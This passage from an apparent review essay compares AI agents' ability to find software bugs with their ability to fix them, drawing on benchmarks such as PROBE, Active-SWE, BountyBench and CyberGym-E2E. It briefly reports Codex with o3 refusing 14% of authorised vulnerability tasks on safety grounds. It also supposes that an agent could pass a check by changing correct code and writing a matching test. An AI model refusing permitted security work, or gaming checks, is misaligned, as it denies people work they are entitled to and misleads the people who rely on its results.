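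The UI-TARS results suggest that the two columns aren't strictly comparable. On its own, UI-TARS triggered 54.92% of the bugs, but with the verifiers it detected 57.02%. A verifier can't detect a bug that was never triggered, so either the agent must have triggered more bugs in the second experiment or the scoring was more generous. Human reviewers scored the agents with verifiers, while GUIJudge scored the agents without them. The discrepancy is small compared with the gain.

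To isolate the effect of dividing the work, researchers would have to compare one session that looks for bugs while acting with a setup where one session acts and a second checks, keeping the model and information the same. Coding-agent harnesses improved results by 9 to 17 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of what better checking can do with the same model. This range is probably a better guide than UI-TARS's 50-point gain.

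### Recognising a bug in a picture

We can also test recognition without exploration. In *VideoGameQA-Bench*, Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures and videos from more than 800 games and asked whether they contained a glitch. The glitches include missing textures, characters in impossible poses, and clipping, in which one object passes through another. The model doesn't play the game or decide where to look, and the question already raises the possibility of a glitch.

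Under these conditions, models from 2024 and 2025 did fairly well. GPT-4o classified 82.8% of 1,000 pictures correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 78.1% of 1,000 videos correctly. The small model Gemma 3 labeled nearly every picture a glitch and scored 46.7%. The hardest cases were slight clipping, contorted bodies, and scenes that take common sense to recognize as wrong, such as a character holding up both hands as if aiming a gun that isn't there.

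A model can correctly answer "yes" without having seen the glitch. When Taesiri and colleagues asked for a bug report instead, the best model described the glitch accurately in 54% of pictures and 52% of videos. In another test, they inserted a glitch into each of 100 short clips and asked GPT-4.1 when it first appeared. The model reported a glitch in 72 of the clips, but placed its first appearance within five seconds of the correct time in only 19. Some of the other 53 answers may have been lucky guesses. A benchmark that only tests whether a model can tell that something is wrong will therefore overestimate how useful the model's reports would be.

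Models did badly even when they had a correct picture to compare against. In one task, they received two pictures of the same scene, one known to be correct, and a list of acceptable differences, such as a change in the weather. They had to decide whether the second picture was also acceptable. The correct picture served as an oracle, so the models didn't have to work out what the scene should look like. Even so, the best score was 45.2%, and models overlooked changes as obvious as candles missing from the foreground.

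Reasoning at length helped models compare pictures but not spot glitches. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 39.6% on comparisons against GPT-4o's 31.6%, but 73.7% on spotting glitches in single pictures against GPT-4o's 82.8%. In *GBQA*, reasoning always helped, perhaps because finding a bug in a text game often means remembering what happened earlier, while reasoning may help less when a model has misread a picture.

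False alarms would be a larger problem in practice than in *VideoGameQA-Bench*, because about half of the benchmark's pictures contained a glitch, while most frames in ordinary footage have none. In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) asked a model about each of 19,738 frames from 41 hours of video that professional testers had recorded. With a single simple prompt, the model answered correctly for 72% of the frames, but half of the frames it flagged had no bug.

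These results all come from older models, and newer ones probably see better. Still, Codex with GPT-6 Astra failed to report 108 of the 255 display bugs it reached in *GUITestScape*. Those bugs were visible on the screen, just as in a picture test. The main difference is that Codex was carrying out a task instead of being asked about each screen. Chen and colleagues could have tested how much this matters by showing Codex the same screens afterwards and asking whether anything was wrong.

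### Training models to find bugs

Gao and colleagues attribute the agents' failures to training. Developers reward GUI agents for completing tasks but not for reporting the obstacles they meet, so the agents learn to get past them. The results in *GUITestScape* fit this explanation. GUI agents, which have had the most training of this kind, detected only 10.4% of the bugs they triggered, compared with 48.3% for the general models. But the GUI agents are also much smaller, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and smaller models do worse at most tasks. Comparing each GUI agent with the same model before its GUI training would help separate the two explanations.

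Another way to test the idea is to train a model to find bugs and see whether it improves. In *RotDroid*, Qin and Jiang (2026) did this for one narrow type of bug, which appears when the user turns a phone on its side. An app should show the same content in both positions, but buttons may overlap or disappear, or typed text may vanish.

Qin and Jiang took matching pairs of upright and sideways screenshots from 623 apps. In some pairs, they damaged one of the screenshots, for example by erasing a button or moving it on top of another. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to tell damaged pairs from undamaged ones, using just under 3,000 examples, half of them damaged. To check that the model hadn't just memorised particular apps, they tested it on apps that weren't in the training data. It recognised rotation bugs better than GPT-5.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model.

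This suggests that poor recognition is partly a matter of training, since a few thousand examples were enough for a small model to outperform much larger ones. Qin and Jiang used the small model on 403 real apps and reported 94 previously unknown bugs, 47 of which developers had confirmed or fixed. But the model only judges pairs of screenshots. Conventional software explores the app, rotates the phone at various points and takes the screenshots. The rotation also provides the oracle, because each screenshot shows what the other should contain. Most bugs have no such comparison to reveal them. The wrong discount in the online shop, for example, would look the same in both orientations.

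In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a broader task, though with program code instead of apps. They had an agent inject bugs into working projects that train machine-learning models. Another agent then had to find and repair the bugs without a description of them or a correct version of the code for comparison. It could run the code and measure how well the resulting model performed.

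The difficulty rose steeply with the number of bugs. Among 14 models, the best solved 95% of the tasks in the easiest group, with one bug each, and 9% in the hardest, with about 50. If a task counts as solved only when the agent has repaired every bug, the score could fall this far even if the agent handled each bug just as well. An agent that finds and repairs each bug with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would repair all 50 in 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of tasks.

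Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on bugs from 200 other projects, and it then rivaled much larger models on their benchmark. Its score on a version of SWE-bench, which tests repair of bugs that are already described, also rose from 24% to 33%, so practice with undescribed bugs carried over to described ones. Training on described bugs might not carry over to undescribed ones, because a model that always receives a description never has to look for the bug. The results don't show whether the model became better at finding bugs or at repairing them, since a model scores on the benchmark only if it does both.

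Both experiments suggest that more relevant training would help, but neither trained an agent to explore an app, trigger bugs and report them. Chen and colleagues propose this as future work, with rewards for each stage. Their scoring method would suit it, because it could reward an agent for triggering a bug even if the agent failed to report it. The training would have to include apps without bugs, so that the agent doesn't learn to report bugs that aren't there. It would also show whether an agent trained to report obstacles becomes worse at getting past them, which matters to anyone who wants one model to do both.

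## The same bug with and without a report

To support the claim that finding bugs is harder than fixing them, Jiang and colleagues compare the models' scores on their games with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 81.4% of the SWE-bench Verified cases but found only 48.4% of the bugs in the games. Every model they list scored lower on the games.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | *GBQA* | Source of the *GBQA* score |
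|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | 48.4% | With thinking |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 33.1% | An earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 22.6% | Without thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 32.3% | Without thinking |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.6% | 37.9% | With thinking |

These gaps are hard to interpret. The SWE-bench cases come from established Python projects, while the games are small and newly written by agents. In SWE-bench, a model works on one issue at a time, whereas an agent in *GBQA* has to divide its steps among all the bugs in a game. The gap also depends on the step budget. With 50 steps per game instead of 500, Opus found 25% of the bugs, which would have widened its gap from 33 percentage points to 56. The SWE-bench scores come from the companies that make the models, so the harnesses differ too.

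Some rows aren't direct comparisons. The Gemini row combines the scores of two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 37% of the bugs with thinking, but the table uses its lower score without thinking. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest SWE-bench score in the table and the second-highest *GBQA* score, so the two benchmarks seem to measure rather different abilities.

A more informative test would be to describe the games' bugs to the same models and ask for repairs. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated something similar on CASTLE, the text adventure with three known bugs. A testing agent with access to the design documents and source code played the game in sessions of up to 300 steps and passed its reports to Claude Code. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In the first session, the tester found the hidden-key and dropped-item bugs, and Claude Code repaired them. In the second, the tester confirmed the repairs and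 found the two-fragment bug, which Claude Code also repaired. The tester confirmed that repair in the third session.

The agents therefore found and repaired all three bugs without human help. Each repair worked on the first attempt, while finding all the bugs took two sessions. This fits the claim that finding is harder, but three bugs in one small game are weak evidence. The tester checked the repairs only along the paths it chose to test, so it could have missed bugs that the repairs introduced elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues also don't mention whether the tester sent Claude Code any false reports. In an automatic loop, a false report could lead the coding agent to change code that already works.

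### Taking the report away

Li and colleagues compared the two tasks directly. Their benchmark, Active-SWE, uses bugs that developers fixed in 87 popular open-source projects in eight programming languages. For each bug, the researchers restored the code from before the fix and withheld the bug report. The agent instead gets lists of bug types to look for and files to review, and has to find and repair high-impact bugs in those files. As in SWE-bench, its patch has to pass the task's tests.

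Li and colleagues also gave the agents the original bug reports for a subset of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 59% of these tasks with the report and 26% without it. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, resolved 58% and 17%, and a third model 57% and 22%. The percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests that the subset had about 100 tasks. In a sample of that size, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

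This comparison is much better evidence than the one between *GBQA* and SWE-bench, because the bugs, models and tests stay the same. It also shows that models with nearly equal repair scores can perform noticeably differently without a report.

The agents still get a large hint, because the files on the list are the ones the developers changed in their fix. In a typical task with one recorded bug, the project has about 900 files and the list contains just one of them. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding other files to GLM-5.2's list:

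| Files to review | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Those in the developers' fix | 15.0% |
| 5 more | 15.0% |
| 10 more | 12.5% |
| 20 more | 10.0% |
| All source files in the project | 2.5% |

These percentages suggest a sample of 40 tasks, in which case the last row represents a single success. Adding a few extra files made little difference, but the agent nearly always failed when it had to review the whole project.

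In another small test, GLM-5.2 reviewed two mature libraries, pflag and Click, each with ten recorded bugs. It resolved none of the 20 when asked to review a whole library at once, and three when it worked through the source files a few at a time. This probably also gave the agent more time per file, so we can't tell whether the narrower instructions or the extra time made the difference. The drop from 58% to 17% applies to a version of the task in which someone has already done most of the search.

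Besides helping an agent find the bug, the report often describes the correct behaviour, which the agent needs to know to recognise the bug and repair it. Li and colleagues' categories of bug include missing business rules, such as a permission check that the developers never wrote. The code alone may give no indication that such a rule exists, so an agent without a report could read the right line and have no reason to change it.

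### Finding a different bug

Suppose a file contains two bugs, and a user has reported only one. An agent with the report fixes that bug and passes. An agent without the report might fix only the other bug and fail, even though that bug could be just as serious. So part of the gap reflects which bugs the agents fixed rather than whether they could find any.

To get some evidence on how often this happens, Li and colleagues asked each agent to write a test for every bug it claimed to have fixed. Each test had to fail before the agent's patch and pass after it, and a judge then decided whether the tests demonstrated real bugs. In 75% of the tasks, Opus 4.8's tests met this standard for every bug it claimed to have fixed, although it resolved the recorded bugs in only 20%.

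An agent could pass the first part of this check by changing behaviour that was already correct and writing a test that expects the new behaviour. The result therefore depends on the judge recognising real bugs. Human experts gave GLM-5.2 68%, compared with the judge's 69%, so the judge doesn't seem to have overstated the score by much.

Experts also checked how many of the real bugs were the recorded ones:

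| Model | Real bugs per task | Tasks with at least one real bug | Share of real bugs that were recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2 | 85% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 90% | 9.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.7 | 90% | 15.6% |

More than 80% of the real bugs that GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 fixed would have earned no credit. *PROBE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in whole projects, where agents found at most 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, although most of the bugs they reported were real.

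The gap in Active-SWE might disappear if any real bug counted. Without a report, Opus found at least one real bug in 85% of the tasks the experts examined, while with a report it repaired the bug described 59% of the time. But this comparison favours the agent without a report, because it can fix whichever bug it finds easiest, while the agent with a report has to fix the one it is given.

The agents' instructions also told them to search exhaustively and not to stop after the first bug. An agent that followed them perfectly would have found the recorded bug along with any others, so missing it was a real failure. The results suggest that the agents are fairly good at finding some bug in a buggy file but much worse at finding all of them, which matters because a user who runs into one bug gets little benefit from the repair of a different one.

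Some failures also have causes other than not finding the bug. Opus found about 0.6 recorded bugs per task by the experts' figures (1.2 × 0.48), far more than its share of resolved tasks would suggest. The sample seems to have been small, so it may have been unusually easy. Opus may also have found some of the recorded bugs but fixed them in ways that failed the developers' tests.

### Security vulnerabilities

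Security benchmarks offer another way to compare finding bugs with fixing them. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 vulnerabilities, found in 25 real software systems, for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a vulnerability without a report, showing that a described vulnerability is real, and patching a described vulnerability.

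| Agent | Find | Demonstrate with a report | Patch with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The first two columns give the fairer comparison, because both tasks end with a program that demonstrates the vulnerability. Success rates were 28 to 63 percentage points lower without a report, even though agents without one could choose any recorded vulnerability in the version they were examining. Zhang and colleagues also gave agents part of the report, such as its title, and success rates rose with the amount of information provided.

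The gap between finding and patching depends more on the harness. o3 patched 90% of the vulnerabilities when run in Codex, but only 35% in the researchers' own simpler harness. Codex with o3 refused to proceed in 14% of cases on safety grounds, so some of its failures may reflect its safety training rather than its ability. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their low discovery rates are now mainly of historical interest.

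*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 920 vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. In one setting, the agent receives an input that crashes the program, along with the crash log, and only has to write a patch. In the other, it receives the code and has to find a vulnerability, demonstrate it and patch it. Any vulnerability counts, which largely removes the objection about agents finding the wrong bug. The researchers checked separately whether the patch also fixed the recorded vulnerability.

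| Model | Patch with crash details | Found any | Found and patched any | Also fixed the recorded one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The agents did worse when they had to find a vulnerability first, even though they could choose any one. They almost always repaired the vulnerabilities they found. GPT-5.4 did so in 97% of cases (65.9 / 67.9), and the other rates were at least 92%. These rates may overstate how well agents repair vulnerabilities in general, because the ones they can find are probably easier to fix than average. But the rates show that most failures in the combined task happened before the agent wrote a patch.

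The size of the gap can also depend on which fixes count as successes. GPT-5.4 patched 87.1% of the vulnerabilities when it had the crash details, and fixed the recorded one in 22.2% of cases when it didn't, a gap of about 65 percentage points. In another 44% of cases, it found and patched a different vulnerability. Including those as successes reduces the gap to 21 points, so about two-thirds of the original gap came from counting only the recorded vulnerability. For Opus with the cost limit, the share was about one-third.

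The gap between the two tasks also depended on the budget. Most agents had $10 and 90 minutes per task. Removing the cost limit raised Opus's success rate at finding and patching bugs from 38% to 63%, but barely changed its success rate at patching alone, so the gap halved from 46 points to 23. A comparison on equal budgets therefore partly measures how much more work it takes to find a bug, not only whether the model can find it.

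Finding bugs also seems to be improving faster than fixing them. Shi and colleagues tested slightly older models on an initial set of 615 vulnerabilities, and the best scores were 82% for patching alone and 23% for finding and patching. The newer models reached 87% and 66% on the larger set. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but the score for patching alone rose by 5 percentage points, while the score for finding and patching rose by 43. Even the newer models are now out of date.

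These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the benchmark covers only memory errors in C or C++ programs, and its tools make the program crash when such an error occurs, which gives agents an unusually clear sign that they have found a bug. Second, Shi and colleagues say that agents in the combined task receive no description of the vulnerability, but elsewhere they describe the agents in successful runs as starting from one. If some agents did have descriptions, the reported discovery rates are too high.

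### Exposing a bug with a test

Agents can also show that they have found a bug by writing a test that fails because of it. *TestExplora* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,552 past bug fixes from 482 projects into tasks of this kind. The model gets documentation of what certain functions should do, and sometimes their code, but no indication of what is wrong. As in *SWT-Bench*, at least one of the model's tests has to fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code.

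Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed 16% of the bugs when given all the relevant code at once. GPT-5-mini exposed 13% in the same setup and 17% as an agent that could explore the project. With five attempts per bug, that agent exposed 30%.

The other measurements give some idea of why it missed the rest. About 94% of the agent's tests passed on the repaired code, so it seldom misunderstood the intended behaviour, although very simple tests would pass even if it had. On average, however, its tests ran fewer than half of the lines that the developers changed to fix the bug. Even a test that runs a faulty line needs a suitable input to expose the bug. For example, an online shop's tests could run every line of the code that calculates discounts but miss a bug that appears only when a customer removes an item from the basket.

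This suggests that the agent had more trouble triggering the bugs than knowing what correct behaviour looks like. But the documentation described correct behaviour unusually well. Another agent had written it after reading the repaired version of each project. When GPT-5-mini had no access to the code, it did six percentage points better with this documentation than with documentation written by people. An agent testing unreleased software wouldn't have documentation based on a repaired version.

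Liu and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with bug reports, so their results don't show how much a report would have helped. Their scoring also gives no credit for exposing an unrecorded bug, since a test for it would fail on both versions of the code.

### Writing a program and finding its bugs

All the paired comparisons here are between finding bugs and working on bugs that someone has already described. None measures whether a model is better at writing a program than at finding the bugs in it, so they don't support the broader claim that finding bugs is harder than writing code. The contest-programming experiment by Sinha and colleagues came closer to testing this, but the models had to break incorrect solutions written by people, and the researchers had favoured solutions with well-hidden bugs.

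In a better test, a model would write many programs from specifications, and a thorough set of hidden tests would identify the bugs. The same model would then get each program and its specification in a new session and try to find those bugs. Researchers could compare the share of required behaviours it implemented correctly with the share of the incorrectly implemented ones it reported.

The model should report the bugs instead of fixing them. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) found that models asked to fix a bug tend to change unrelated code. A model that rewrote the shop's discount code from scratch might remove the bug without identifying it, and a benchmark that only ran tests on the patch would count this as a success.

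This experiment could still make finding bugs look harder than it usually is. The bugs left in a model's own programs come partly from cases it didn't consider, such as a customer removing an item, and it may overlook the same cases when it tests them. Having models also test each other's programs would show how much of the difficulty comes from a model missing the same cases twice.

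## Bugs in real software: what agents find and what maintainers fix

In Active-SWE, agents without a bug report often fixed a real bug other than the recorded one, even though they knew which files to search. *PROBE*, published in October 2026, also withholds the list of files. An agent receives a whole project and reports every bug it can find. The answer key consists of the bugs that the project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, later fixed.

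### Eighteen months of fixes

The researchers chose 20 actively developed projects in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, including a web framework, a charting library and several PDF tools. They took each project's code as it stood on 1 January 2025 and examined the 13,254 changes that developers made over the next 18 months. Language models picked out 4,296 changes that corrected wrong behaviour, separated the individual bugs in them, and identified 2,457 bugs that already existed in the January code. Because the method starts from code changes, it includes bugs that developers fixed without anyone filing a report.

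The list contains some mistakes. The researchers checked 100 entries by hand and rejected 12, while an agent that reviewed all 2,457 rejected 8.5%. The researchers and the agent agreed on which entries were wrong only slightly more often than chance would predict, so the researchers kept the whole list. If a tenth of the entries are wrong, a perfect tester would reach only about 90% recall, but that limit matters little when the best agent reaches 21%.

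### One session or 740

When an agent had to audit a whole project in one session, it filed a few reports and stopped. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 filed 86 reports in total, about four per project, although the average project had 123 recorded bugs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna filed 65.

The researchers then divided the projects' 4,468 source files into 740 groups and started a new session for each group. The most complex files got a session to themselves. The agent could read the whole project but only had to review its assigned files. The full harness also gave it a description of the project and extracts from related code. In the table below, precision treats a report as correct only if it matches a recorded bug.

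| Model and set-up | Reports | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, one session per project | 86 | 0.6% | 17.4% | $94 |
| Sonnet 5, 740 sessions with a short prompt | 1,656 | 5.3% | 8.0% | $487 |
| Sonnet 5, full harness | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| Luna, one session per project | 65 | 0.9% | 32.3% | $1 |
| Luna, 740 sessions with a short prompt | 1,826 | 5.8% | 8.3% | $18 |
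| Luna, full harness | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | $15 |

Recall rose roughly tenfold, mostly because the work was split up. Part of the increase came from the agents doing more work. Luna found about eight times as many recorded bugs at about 15 times the cost, while Sonnet 5 found 13 times as many at 4.5 times the cost. The agents seem to have stopped far too early when they could choose when to stop.

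The researchers tested ten models in the full harness, nine of them on all 20 projects. These are some of the results:

| Model | Reports | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, highest effort | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
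| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, lowest effort | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |

Recall depended mostly on how many reports a model filed (the correlation was 0.94), while precision hardly changed. More reasoning tripled Luna's recall, but its reports were no more likely to match a maintainer's fix.

Recall also varied a lot between projects. Average recall was over 40% for liquidjs, a template engine, and 3% for sqlglot, a parser for database queries that accounts for 512 of the recorded bugs. Leaving out sqlglot would raise Sol's recall from 21% to about 24%.

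### Real bugs that nobody fixed

Precision was 8%, but most of the reports that matched no recorded bug also seem to describe real bugs. The researchers gave 100 reports from each of nine models to a panel of language models. Each judge had access to the code and had to demonstrate the bug with an input that a real user might supply. If the first two judges disagreed, two others decided. Excluding inconclusive cases, the panel confirmed 96% of the reports that matched a recorded bug and 84% of those that didn't. Each model's overall confirmation rate ranged from 64% for Sonnet 5 to 95% for Sol and GPT-5.4.

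The panel may have been somewhat lenient. One of the researchers graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The panel accepted 35 of the 43 unsure cases and nine of the 34 rejected ones, and rejected none that the researcher had confirmed. By the researcher's standard, the share of real bugs was between 57% (103 / 180) and 81% (146 / 180), depending on how many of the unsure cases were real, which is still far above 8%.

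Low precision is partly unavoidable here, because maintainers didn't stop fixing old bugs after 18 months. A perfect tester in January 2025 would also have reported the bugs that they will fix in 2027, and the scoring would count those reports as wrong. By fitting curves to the rate of fixes, the researchers estimate that maintainers will fix between 5,195 and 5,884 of the January bugs within five years, and between 7,197 and 9,389 within ten. If a tester reported exactly those bugs, its precision would be between

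2,457 / 9,389 ≈ 26% and 2,457 / 5,195 ≈ 47%

These figures extrapolate far beyond the 18 months of observed data. The three curves fit those months roughly equally well, but their estimates of how many bugs maintainers will eventually fix range from 13,000 to nearly 750,000.

The agents fall well short of even the lower limit. If their 7% precision is extended to ten years of fixes in the same way, between 21% and 27% of their reports would match a fix. So at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs that agents report would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Some of these may be trivial, and others may be serious bugs that the maintainers don't know about. Sending maintainers a sample of the reports would help separate the two.

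### How the bugs differ

The researchers had language models sort all the bugs into 33 types and judge what it would take to observe each one. The table shows some of the largest differences, then the conditions for observing a bug.

| Type of bug or condition | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled edge value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
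| Missing code for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Needs a specific input | 74.3% | 83.9% |
| Needs a specific environment, such as one operating system | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| Needs particular timing or a heavy load | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Needs someone to use the interface or look at the output | 3.8% | 0.7% |

Suppose the online shop promises a discount on baskets of $50 or more, but the code gives it only to baskets of more than $50. A reader can spot this mistake in a single line. Now suppose the shop accepts gift cards, but the refund code doesn't handle them. Every line may be correct, and the mistake is that some lines are missing. An agent reading the refund code may never think of gift cards, but the first customer to return something bought with one will run into the problem.

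This probably explains some of the difference, because maintainers learn about many bugs from users. The difference may also reflect which bugs maintainers choose to fix. The agents' column includes false reports as well as real bugs.

The agents in *PROBE* could run code, but they mainly inspected it. Bugs that only show up when someone uses the program can't alone explain their low recall. Only 21% of the maintainers' fixes are for bugs that require a particular environment, particular timing, or a look at the output to detect, so an agent that missed all of them and found everything else would still have a recall of 79%.

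Using the program might help indirectly, since someone who tries realistic inputs is more likely to encounter a missing case. *PROBE* doesn't test this, and many of its projects are libraries that other programs call, with no screens to click through. The results from *GUITestScape* suggest that using a program wouldn't be enough, because agents there triggered many bugs without recognising them. A direct test would give one agent the code and another the running program, then score both on the same list of bugs.

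### What repeated runs add

Luna audited all the projects ten times. On average, one run repeated 57% of another run's findings. Within a given type of bug, a run typically found about six times as large a share of another run's findings as of the maintainers' bugs. Other models also tended to find the same bugs as Luna, so a second model doesn't provide an independent check. They found 87% of the recorded bugs that Luna had found in every one of nine runs, but just 5% of those it had never found.

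Pooling several runs still helped. Five runs of Meta's Muse Spark together found 26.7% of the recorded bugs, compared with 15.9% for an average run. That is more than Sol's best run found, and it cost less, at about $820. But someone would have to sort through the five runs' 15,233 distinct findings to get about 656 recorded bugs. Keeping only repeated findings leaves fewer to check and raises precision. The findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs had a precision of 10.5%, up from 7%.

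The researchers model this by assuming that each possible finding *k* has a fixed probability *pₖ* of appearing in any one run. A few findings turn up in nearly every run, while a great many have only a tiny chance of appearing. In the version of the model that fits best, the expected number of distinct findings after *r* runs eventually grows in proportion to *r*^σ, where σ is about 0.29 for Luna. Once it does, each doubling of the number of runs would add about 22%, because 2^0.29 ≈ 1.22. Going from five runs to ten actually added 31%, from 5,689 findings to 7,472.

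In this model the number of findings never stops growing, but a project contains a finite number of bugs. After enough runs, nearly all the new findings would have to be false. Ten runs are too few to tell when that would happen, but they suggest that a company shouldn't expect to find every bug by repeating the same audit.

### Games, websites and Python packages

Some researchers have had agents look for bugs in software that people use. Their studies show what agents find outside a benchmark, but leave out much of the information needed to judge how well the agents did.

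*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* reports a test of TITAN on 20 quests from two commercial online games, with bugs that the games' developers had already recorded. TITAN completed 95% of its attempts and found 15 of the bugs. Three professional testers who were new to the games completed every attempt but found only three to five bugs (two tallies in the study disagree). The testers concentrated on finishing the quests efficiently, while TITAN's instructions encouraged detours. In one quest, TITAN discovered that the game sometimes accepted five defeated enemies instead of the required six.

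Eleven of the 15 bugs TITAN found were crashes, which it detected by monitoring the game program, so recognising them took no judgement. About 30% of its alarms were false. Its developers say eight game-testing operations now use TITAN, but they don't report how many bugs it has found there or how much human work it has saved.

In *AI Agents for Web Testing*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran an agent called WebProber on the personal websites of 120 academics. It found 29 real usability problems, such as a link to the wrong paper and a spring course with a "fall break" in its schedule. But 85% of its reports were false, which implies that people had to read about 190 reports to find the 29 real problems. Most of the false alarms came from the software that controlled the browser. For example, its security settings blocked some PDF files, and the agent reported these as faults in the websites.

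To estimate what WebProber missed, Ye and colleagues searched 80 of the sites by hand and found 32 problems. WebProber had found 19 of them, or 59%. The problems it missed were usually on pages several clicks from the start, which it never reached. Personal websites are small, so this would probably be a bigger obstacle on an online shop with thousands of pages. The study doesn't show how many of the 29 problems the sites' owners considered worth fixing.

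Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave their agent a better oracle. In property-based testing, a developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. In the shop, one such rule is that adding an item and then removing it should restore the original total:

total(remove(add(basket, item), item)) = total(basket)

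A $40 lamp and a $20 mug break this rule, because the total goes from $40 to $54 and then to $36. The tool can detect the bug without any information about discounts. Finding good rules is usually the hard part, so Maaz and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 derive them from the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages.

The agent filed 984 reports at a cost of $5,474. The researchers had the model score the reports, drew 50 at random from the top-scoring 80%, and judged 56% of them to be real bugs and 32% to be worth reporting. They calculate a cost of $9.93 per real bug, which is probably a little low because the sample excluded the lowest-scoring reports. If none of those described a real bug, the cost would be about $12. Neither figure includes the time people spent checking the reports. Deciding what counted as a bug was hard, and the two reviewers often disagreed at first.

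A stricter ranking produced a more useful list, in which 18 of the top 21 reports were real bugs. The researchers sent five bugs to maintainers, who accepted three patches, including one for NumPy, a widely used mathematics library. In a fourth case, the agent reported that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the function also supports an older calendar, so a rule that seemed obviously right was the wrong oracle for that function.

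*PROBE* also tested this method. With Luna as the model, the method found 0.9% of the recorded bugs in the Python projects, compared with 6.1% for the full code-reading harness. A larger share of its reports matched a recorded bug, 15.5% against 6.7% for the harness. That difference may not be reliable, since the 15.5% represents only about 15 of 97 reports, and the share fell to 8.9% when Luna reasoned for longer.

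### Security flaws by the thousand

These numbers are far smaller than those from AI security scans in 2026. In April, Anthropic started giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

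Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

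The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. This rate is high, but it covers only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, so the rest might be less reliable. The rows also don't form a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a confirmed finding may be one that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate therefore measures how often the model describes a real flaw, not how often the finding is new and useful to maintainers. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 90.6% as real but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%.

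*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. It counted only 217 entries marked as fixed, compared with 629 patches on the dashboard. Both numbers are small next to the 5,087 reports, partly because patches take time and maintainers have more reports than they can handle. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

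Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the file-transfer tool curl, has published one of the most detailed accounts from the receiving end. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers reached these verdicts:

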